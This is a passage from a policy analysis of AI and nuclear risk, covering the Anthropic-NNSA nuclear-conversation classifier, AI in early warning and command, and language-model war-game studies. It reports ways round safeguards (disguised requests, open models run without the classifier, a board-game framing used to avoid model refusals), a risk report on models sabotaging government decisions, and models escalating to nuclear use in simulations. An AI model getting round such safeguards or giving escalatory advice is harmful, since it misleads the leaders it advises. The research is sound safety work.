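The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has similar priorities. Its 2026 edition has a section on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear weapons. According to the report, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It contains no comparable finding on nuclear weapons. It also has no section on military use, so it offers ministers little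 help with AI in early warning or nuclear command. Both gaps weaken the case for a summit to act on nuclear risk now, but they could also be a reason to ask the report's experts for a chapter on it.

### The partnership with the US nuclear weapons agency

One solution to the secrecy problem is to let people with security clearance do the testing. Anthropic did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that NNSA staff had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The agency later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

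After a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a safeguard together. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic, whose staff used them to build a classifier.

Anthropic and the NNSA could not test the classifier on real conversations, because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

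Anthropic announced the classifier's results on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) led with its 96% accuracy. The classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the innocent ones.

Those three numbers are consistent only if about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real traffic, very few of the people who ask Claude about nuclear weapons have bad intentions. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts, which suggests that only about 80 were innocent. A classifier could get all 80 right and still wrongly flag 2% or 3% of innocent nuclear conversations in real use. With millions of users, these false alarms could greatly outnumber the real threats.

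When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic found that using another tool to summarise several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of the company's own testers, who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts without knowing it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's announcement gave no error rate for real conversations. A skilled user who tries to disguise a request would be a harder test than a clear artificial example.

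A classifier can also only catch misuse in the conversations it monitors. At its launch, the nuclear classifier monitored only some of Claude's traffic, as an experiment. Anthropic's more established biological classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

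Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. American companies could do so fairly easily, but the NNSA would be unlikely to give its list to a Chinese developer. However, the other nuclear-armed states have their own weapons experts, who could test their own country's models in the same way without exchanging secrets. Open models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem because a user who runs one privately can leave the classifier out.

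### What a government does with a model

These safeguards all deal with what a user can get out of a model, not with a government's use of a model in its own nuclear forces. Even a perfect classifier would allow an officer's request for a summary of early-warning data, because the officer is not trying to learn how to make a bomb. Armed forces already use commercial models for other work.

Beyond its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's framework also considers some risks of governments using AI. The policy says that its threshold for misaligned AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) may one day apply to models used inside governments. The Risk Report examines how a model might sabotage decisions in a major government, and it takes into account innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. But the purpose is to find out whether the model can be trusted, and neither document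 sets out which nuclear tasks a government should keep away from AI or how long a president should have to question its advice.

A developer could refuse to sell a model for nuclear weapons work, or restrict that work in a contract. It would still depend on the customer to respect the terms, and if the model runs on a classified network, the developer may have no way to check whether the customer does.

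## How could AI change the chance of nuclear war?

AI could make nuclear war more or less likely even if no government lets a machine launch a weapon. It could change what officers see on a warning screen, how long a president has to think, and whether a country believes its missiles would survive an attack. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared the use of AI around nuclear weapons with swarms of autonomous weapons. They doubted that swarms could soon kill on a global scale, because of cost and limits on production. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in the use of AI around nuclear weapons.

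Nobody can measure these effects directly. Much of the evidence comes from past false alarms and from research on how people treat machine advice in other kinds of work. This evidence is better at showing how a war might start than how likely one is.

### Early warning

American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile. Software already does much of the data processing, as Austin Long, a former official on the US Joint Staff, points out in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Newer AI could compare the data with records of earlier launches and add intelligence on whether the other side has put its nuclear forces on alert.

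AI could prevent some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The software could also look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.

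The software could also report an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one because the missile is of a new type or flies in an unusual way. Reducing one error often increases the other, and a government that fears missing an attack may choose the more sensitive setting. An enemy could tamper with the data used to train the system. Long expects AI to add a modest risk of false alarms compared with the risk in today's semi-automated system. That is an informed judgment, but he gives no error rates for either system.

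Recognising a missile is also easier than recognising an attack. Armed forces have observed many missile launches, so an AI system would have plenty of data to learn from. Whether a launch is the start of a war depends on politics and other world events, and Agahi warns that an AI system may lack this context.

In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes Oko as partially automated and attributes the alarm to a malfunction. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than the five missiles the system showed.

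People who favour AI in early warning can argue that better software might have recognised the cause of the false alarm, which was probably sunlight reflecting off clouds. But Petrov's reasoning drew on his knowledge of nuclear strategy rather than on the sensors. He also knew that Oko was new and didn't fully trust it, and a system with an excellent record would have been harder to doubt.

### Launch on warning and the time to decide

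Petrov's alarm was so dangerous because a country may decide to retaliate before any warhead has landed. This posture, known as launch on warning, protects land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaders have to act on sensor data alone. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detection, checks and phone calls use up part of that time.

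The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, though American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors would have to confirm the warning. Su and colleagues note that outside experts describe Russia's posture in similar terms. American officials believe China is moving toward the same posture. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese rocket force officer, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land.

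Nuclear-armed neighbours have even less time to assess an incoming missile. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its own response.

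Supporters of AI hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time. This would help, since a president who learns of a possible attack three minutes earlier can use those minutes to ask questions. But at a 2025 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists, some experts feared that quick machine analysis could encourage quick decisions, and that if both sides speed up, neither will have more time than before. Participants also noted that governments could gain time in other ways, including changes of doctrine, and that nobody had properly compared these with AI.

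A speaker at the federation's 2026 roundtable argued that the slowness of diplomacy and other human channels can help calm a crisis. Software that removes every delay would remove that benefit.

### An illustrative calculation

A better warning system does not necessarily make a mistaken launch less likely. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any day. Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 real attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would be real (99 out of 10,099), so an officer who assumed that every alarm was false would nearly always be right.

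If AI made false alarms ten times rarer without changing the detection rate, there would be 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. About 9% of alarms would then be real, which is a large improvement, but most would still be false.

Suppose the people who check the alarms fail to catch 1% of false alarms with the old system. If they were just as careful with the new one, the number of uncaught false alarms would also fall by a factor of ten. But automation bias could make them trust the new system too readily.

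| System | False alarms per million days | Share that people fail to catch | Uncaught false alarms per million days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| New, equally careful staff | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| New, less careful staff | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| New, much less careful staff | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Once people miss more than 10% of false alarms, the better machine leaves the country in more danger than the old one did.

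There is some reason to think such a large drop in care is possible. Participants at the federation's 2025 workshop heard that considerable research finds people follow machine instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. People also lose skills they no longer practise. In the example, the old system raises a false alarm about once every 27 years and the new one about once every 274 years, so most officers using the new system would finish their careers without seeing one. Armed forces could make up for this with drills, but a drill does not carry the same stress. No public measurement of automation bias among nuclear warning crews exists, so the 10% threshold identifies a concern but does not predict what will happen.

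The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every day and that alarms are independent of each other. Neither is true in a crisis. If the daily chance of attack rose to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the old system would be real about 91% of the time. Officers would then have good reason to believe it, so a false alarm during a crisis is very dangerous. False alarms might also become more common, because both sides would be moving forces and interfering with each other's sensors.

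The example also leaves out the harm from failing to detect a real attack. And an uncaught false alarm would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, because other sensors may show no attack, senior officers may doubt the alarm, or a president may decide to wait.

### Intelligence, advice and orders

Besides early warnings, leaders receive information from intelligence fusion, which combines satellite images, intercepted messages, radar data and reports from human sources into one picture. There is far more material than analysts can read, so AI could find connections they would miss. American analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images, some of which are used in targeting. Long thinks this may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when American forces hit the wrong building.

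Agahi gives a more worrying example. The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in its 2026 war with Iran, and a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Public information doesn't show how much AI contributed to that mistake. Still, analysing out-of-date or mistaken intelligence faster only produces wrong answers sooner. Combining reports can also hide how weak the evidence is, because three reports from one faulty source may look like independent confirmation.

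Decision support is harder to judge because it covers so much. An American president has a binder of reference material on nuclear options, known as the Black Book. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Long imagines replacing it step by step. A tablet could show the same pages, then link them to databases, then suggest information the president hadn't asked for, and finally recommend a course of action. Each step looks reasonable after the one before, but Long thinks each probably adds risk.

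A good AI adviser could correct a false claim during a discussion or point out an option short of nuclear use. But the Arms Control Association warns that a list of options generated by an algorithm might leave out creative ones that people would think of. Designers would also have little data to train it on, because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. Some researchers have instead tested language models in simulated crises, and the results have not reassured them.

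Nuclear communications have received less attention. AI could help verify that a message is genuine, or find a new route for an order after an attack has cut the usual links. This could make a country safer, because a president who trusts that an order will get through after an attack has less reason to send it before one. But a fault or an intruder could block a genuine order, including an order to stop, or help a false one pass as real.

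Long also considers AI that reassigns targets during a war, for example when a missile fails at launch and another has to replace it. This might let a country keep fewer weapons. But he puts software that could redesign an attack in real time among the riskiest uses, even if it needed a president's authorisation to do so.

Some of AI's clearest benefits are in routine work that doesn't involve the launch decision. AI could predict when equipment will fail, keep track of spare parts and help with warhead safety. Long suggests that it might prevent errors like those of 2007, when an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country. It might also help inspectors check that countries are complying with arms-control agreements. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, accepts many of these benefits but thinks they probably don't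 outweigh the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement in a launch.

### Dangers from outside the command system

A country that keeps AI out of its own nuclear command can still face new dangers from a rival's AI. The most direct danger is a cyberattack on the computers that detect an attack or carry orders. Models such as OpenAI's Astra can help attackers find flaws and move faster. Much of the older American command system is analogue, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) warns that the digital replacement will be faster but bring new vulnerabilities.

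A cyberattack could cause a nuclear war even if the attacker doesn't want one. Su and colleagues cite talks in which American and Chinese experts worried about spying on nuclear networks and about attacks on systems with both military and civilian uses, even attacks not meant to affect nuclear operations. If a country finds an intruder in its warning network, it can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing to disable the network before a first strike. A third party might even break in to provoke a conflict between two other countries.

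Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) cites the use of AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack as its example of recent American progress. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but defenders of old military systems often can't install fixes quickly.

Physical attacks raise a similar problem. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones guided by AI damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and neither did Pakistan after the BrahMos strike. These cases suggest that an attack on nuclear-related equipment does not automatically lead to nuclear war, but two lucky outcomes are weak evidence that such attacks are safe.

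*Finding hidden missiles* could do more lasting damage to deterrence. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to narrow the search for submarines and mobile launchers. According to Su and colleagues, research at Tsinghua University in Beijing describes growing concern in China and Russia that better tracking will threaten their mobile missiles. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, instead raises concerns about the tracking of submarines and proposes mobile missiles as a backup.

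Chinese experts fear that AI will expose weapons that American experts consider safe. To disarm a rival, a country would have to find nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at the same moment, which is much harder than finding one submarine. But a government that fears being disarmed may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its weapons as soon as it detects an incoming attack. Better tracking by one country can therefore make another country's false alarms more dangerous.

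*AI-generated deception* could influence people without any access to nuclear computers. Shanahan suggests that an enemy could fake a video of a political or military leader during a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning signs and military messages. A faked announcement of mobilisation would be most convincing if real troops were moving that day. Officials could check it through other channels, but only if they had time and the other side responded. A genuine offer to back down might also fail because its recipients suspect it is fake.

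Finally, a country may fear that its rival's lead in AI will become permanent. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, as saying that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He was urging American officials to move faster, but an official in Beijing or Moscow could take his words as a warning that their country's deterrent will soon stop working.

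If leaders believed a forecast that a rival would gain a dangerous lead in AI, they might conclude that waiting was riskier than acting now. They could build up their arsenal, sabotage the rival's AI programme or, in the worst case, threaten war while the threat was still credible. This is the most speculative of the dangers. No country has attacked another to stop it from gaining a lead in AI, and a leader would have to be extremely confident in a forecast to risk nuclear war over it. But this danger is also the one most closely tied to the general-purpose models that AI summits discuss, since a breakthrough in such a model could alarm a rival even if no armed force had used it.

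### What is known about national plans

The United States has published far more about its plans than Russia or China. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that people would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. Hays also cites a policy statement in the defence act for 2025, in which Congress said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must take positive action to carry out a launch order.

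Despite Cotton's enthusiasm, nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be an American priority. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that such uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. At the federation's workshop in early 2025, participants knew of no agreed American guidance for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3.

Much less evidence is available for China. It is building a network of early-warning satellites and radars, and command posts are thought to combine the data. Su and colleagues caution that AI has not yet been directly associated with the Chinese, American or Russian efforts to support launch on warning. Chinese experts have raised some of the same worries as Western ones. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, has argued that people would doubt the output of AI in nuclear control systems in an emergency because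 the AI is opaque.

Russia had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons by October 2025. Western research institutes report that Russian experts broadly want people to stay at the centre of decisions on nuclear use. This is only partly reassuring, because experts who publish do not necessarily know what engineers are building. The Soviet Union did build Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could enable retaliation without a further order from the leadership once certain conditions were met.

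Observers disagree about how fast militaries are adding AI to nuclear command systems. Daryl Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were "racing" to add AI to both conventional and nuclear command systems. A year earlier, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) explains that armed forces have used rule-based AI in these systems since the Cold War, but that it has little in common with modern deep learning, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. There is little public evidence of deep learning in these systems, and secrecy makes it hard to know what to conclude from that.

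### The blurred edge of NC3

Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, argues that people looking for AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may be looking in the wrong place. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. AI is spreading quickly through the vast number of ordinary military sensors and networks that feed into them, or could.

AI could mislead a president about a nuclear threat even if no AI is part of the nuclear command system. For example, an image-recognition program could wrongly label a line of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst could then put the finding in a daily summary, a second program could use the summary to estimate the enemy's readiness, and an officer could include the estimate in a briefing for the president. The president may then believe that the enemy is preparing to launch, and the people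 in the room may not know that the claim came from a program.

The Pentagon is seeking AI for missile defence, which is closely related to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit invited companies, in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, to propose AI that would combine satellite images, radar data and classified reports on missile threats. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, ideally within two, and must supply both human operators and automated command systems. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents this as a missile-defence project, and the request does not describe it as part of NC3.

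The request sensibly requires the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and where its data came from. Speed matters a great deal for missile defence, where an interceptor may have only moments to hit its target, but a president gains almost nothing from seeing an assessment three seconds sooner. If officers later used the same assessment to judge whether a nuclear attack had begun, they would be relying on a tool that the Pentagon had ordered for a different job.

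Shanahan has a similar concern about chatbots, which American agencies were testing for general work in 2025. He considered the models of that time too unreliable for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so parts of that judgment may be out of date. His point about hidden influence still applies, because people will question a better model less, even though it may be wrong less often.

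### Why a human in the loop does not settle the matter

Governments usually answer these worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person has to approve the decision. This promise is valuable because it rules out the simplest disaster, in which a faulty program launches missiles by itself, and because a sceptical person can recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did.

But the person needs something to check the warning against. Petrov could compare the alarm with his own idea of how a war would begin. If AI has sorted the sensor data, written the intelligence summary and listed the options, a president may have no independent source to check them against. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that when machines have shortened the time for a decision so much that people need AI to keep up, it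 is unclear what human control still means.

Governments also mean different things by the phrase. Saltini found that all five recognised nuclear powers supported human oversight, but could not tell how far their interpretations overlapped. One government might require a person to check the raw sensor data, while another might only require a person to turn the final key. Cotton's version is fairly broad because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out, but someone still has to decide which of the thousands of programs that shape a briefing are "critical".

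Several of the dangers would remain even if every country kept AI out of its NC3 and gave its leaders plenty of time to decide. A country's president might know that a rival can track its submarines, or believe that the rival's lead in AI will soon be irreversible. That president could read every report carefully, consult human advisers, and still choose to use nuclear weapons before losing them.

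## What do simulated crises show, and would a state let AI decide on launch?

If AI helps brief a president during a crisis, its advice matters. To study what it might advise, researchers have had language models play or advise national leaders in invented crises. The best-known experiment came from King's College London in February 2026, and news outlets reported that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. But one of the models involved has since taken part in two other experiments, and it chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time in one and at least 93% of the time in the other.

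### The King's College London games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals of around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while State Beta had a far larger army.

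On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but not the score Payne had given it. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, when the side holding more territory won.

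Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even an alert, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

The 95% figure is used for both nuclear signalling (alerts, threats and demonstrations) and tactical nuclear use (limited strikes on military targets). King's College London's press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for signalling, which both sides did in 95% of games, but also quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one side made a tactical strike in 20 of the 21 games.

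Even the second figure may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, but two of the higher-scoring actions are threats to destroy cities, which a player can make without firing a weapon. Claude once chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
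|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The average for tactical nuclear use is 76%. It is lower than 95% because a game counts towards the 95% even if only one of its two players uses tactical nuclear weapons. This is probably why Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75%.

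Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to strategic nuclear war. A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* drew attention to this. Three cases are far too few to support a ratio. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, so they may also have inflated the count of tactical strikes.

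Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18% of the time after an action at the tactical level or above. The models had eight concessions available, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but none chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when games had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. He also admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, which included an enemy about to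 strike first and a plot to overthrow the government.

### How much the rules explain

A sceptic could reply that Payne's game rewards escalation. The player who took the more extreme action gained ground, and the scoring gave threats against cities their full value only after someone had crossed the tactical threshold. Some scenarios also pushed players hard towards escalation. In the first-strike crisis, Payne told the players that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that attacked was partly following its instructions.

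The rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved so differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis about the loyalty of allies, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns. Payne is concerned that governments already use AI for analysis and advice without knowing how it reasons about such a crisis. He doesn't suggest that anyone wants to put a chatbot in charge of a nuclear arsenal.

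### What other experiments found

In an earlier study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict it. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in which people reward better answers.

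Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment to test whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. They used a small model from Mistral and ran each version ten times. Prompting the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

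That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The tests covered only one small model, which still escalated somewhat with the best prompt. A lower score also doesn't mean better advice, since a model that always recommended backing down would score very well. And if a fifty-word prompt can make a model less aggressive, another can presumably make it more so, perhaps without the user noticing.

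The language a model works in can also affect whether it launches. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in which a nuclear attack would guarantee victory over an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. In a version where the attacker was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93% to 37%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. A developer who tests a model only in English may therefore not know how it will advise a government that works in another language.

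Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. This makes the very high launch rates less alarming, although a military contractor could use the same framing or remove the refusals.

The largest experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives a much calmer picture. This project of CSIS and the AI testing company Scale AI put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios were about escalation, and in those each model had to recommend one of five actions. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats between 8% and 22% of the time.

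GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state over many turns, with territory as the prize | At least once in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move that guarantees victory without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

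Part of the gap arises because one percentage is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If the turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 27% of games of that length. That is still well below 64%, so differences in rules and stories must account for much of the remaining gap. None of these percentages is a forecast of what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

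If a model is used as an adviser, its inconsistency is perhaps more worrying than its average answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. In escalation scenarios, models gave the same answer all five times in 43% of cases. In 24%, the five answers included at least one nuclear threat or strike and at least one non-nuclear option. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

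The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often for some countries than for others, on average in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against.

It has no human answers either, and the lack of a good human comparison is the biggest gap in this research. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They reported that the models "can be more aggressive", but their game had no nuclear options. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves with a database of real crises from 1945 to 2015. Since none of those crises ended in a nuclear attack, the records can show how often leaders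 made threats or backed down, but not how many would have used a nuclear weapon if the crisis had worsened.

### The case that no leader would delegate

The New York Post nevertheless said that "bloodthirsty" models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology at the think tank New America (not the philosopher of the same name), called this accurate in his June 2026 commentary for AI Frontiers. But Payne's games had no human players, so they don't appear to support the comparison. Singer's main argument, however, is that such experiments study a situation that will not arise.

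Singer gives several reasons to doubt that a state would let AI decide on launch. AI would have to withstand enemies who feed it false data, which has proved very difficult, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. American law and a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi also stand in the way. Singer puts most weight on politics, because technology and laws can change. He thinks elected leaders are too sure of their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that voters would punish anyone who proposed it. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

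Singer also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for conventional war, where they must find and hit thousands of moving targets. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published, none of which was for using AI in nuclear decisions.

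This is useful evidence about where the Chinese military is spending its effort, but weaker evidence about AI's role in nuclear decisions. A government would be unlikely to advertise a project on nuclear launch decisions, and software for early warning or intelligence could affect such a decision without anyone describing it as a nuclear project. The argument about targets also has an exception, since some nuclear targets, such as mobile missile launchers, move.

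In AI Frontiers, Singer worries that the attention to machines launching missiles draws money and political effort away from three other dangers.

Singer thinks leaders see AI as an arms race in which second place may mean permanent defeat. Countries have often lagged behind in other arms races without feeling helpless. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still posed a serious threat. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700.

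Misperception makes this worse, because spies can't measure the military value of a rival's AI the way they can count its warships. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Singer thinks those mistakes contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Speed is the danger Singer most wants governments to regulate. Hypersonic glide weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the target country detects them late. He estimates that they could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

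This last point is in some tension with Singer's claim that nuclear forces don't face the time pressure that drives armies to adopt AI. The weapons he describes would create that pressure, and a president with six minutes to decide would have more reason to want a machine's help than one with thirty.

### Advice and automatic retaliation

One reader of Singer's essay made two objections in the comments. The first was that AI could influence a leader who still makes the final decision. If a system knew more than any human adviser and could answer any question immediately, the reader doubted that a president would refuse to consult it, even as one adviser among many. Singer thinks a president is very unlikely even to consult such a system. But his argument from self-confidence is weaker here, because confident leaders regularly take advice and still feel that the decision is theirs.

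AI in warning and intelligence work can also influence a president who never uses a chatbot. For this reason, Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, calls the nuclear powers' assurance that they keep AI out of their launch systems "true but misleading". Shanahan proposes requiring American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That seems a sensible minimum, given how often the models in the CSIS benchmark changed their answers, because a president would at least know to ask whether anyone had run the question more than once.

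Leaders who would never let a machine start a war may still want one to retaliate if they are killed. The Soviet Union built its semi-automated Perimetr system (nicknamed Dead Hand) in the 1980s for this purpose. According to most published accounts, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

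This example supports both sides. It supports Singer because Soviet leaders kept people in the system, even for a war in which they themselves would be dead. But the government also arranged in advance for machines to do part of the work, and leaders' pride in their own judgment would not prevent that. There was an argument that the system, like reliable communications, made the world safer by reducing the pressure to launch early. A country that fears losing its leadership in a first strike could find the same argument attractive today, and modern AI could take over more of the crew's job.

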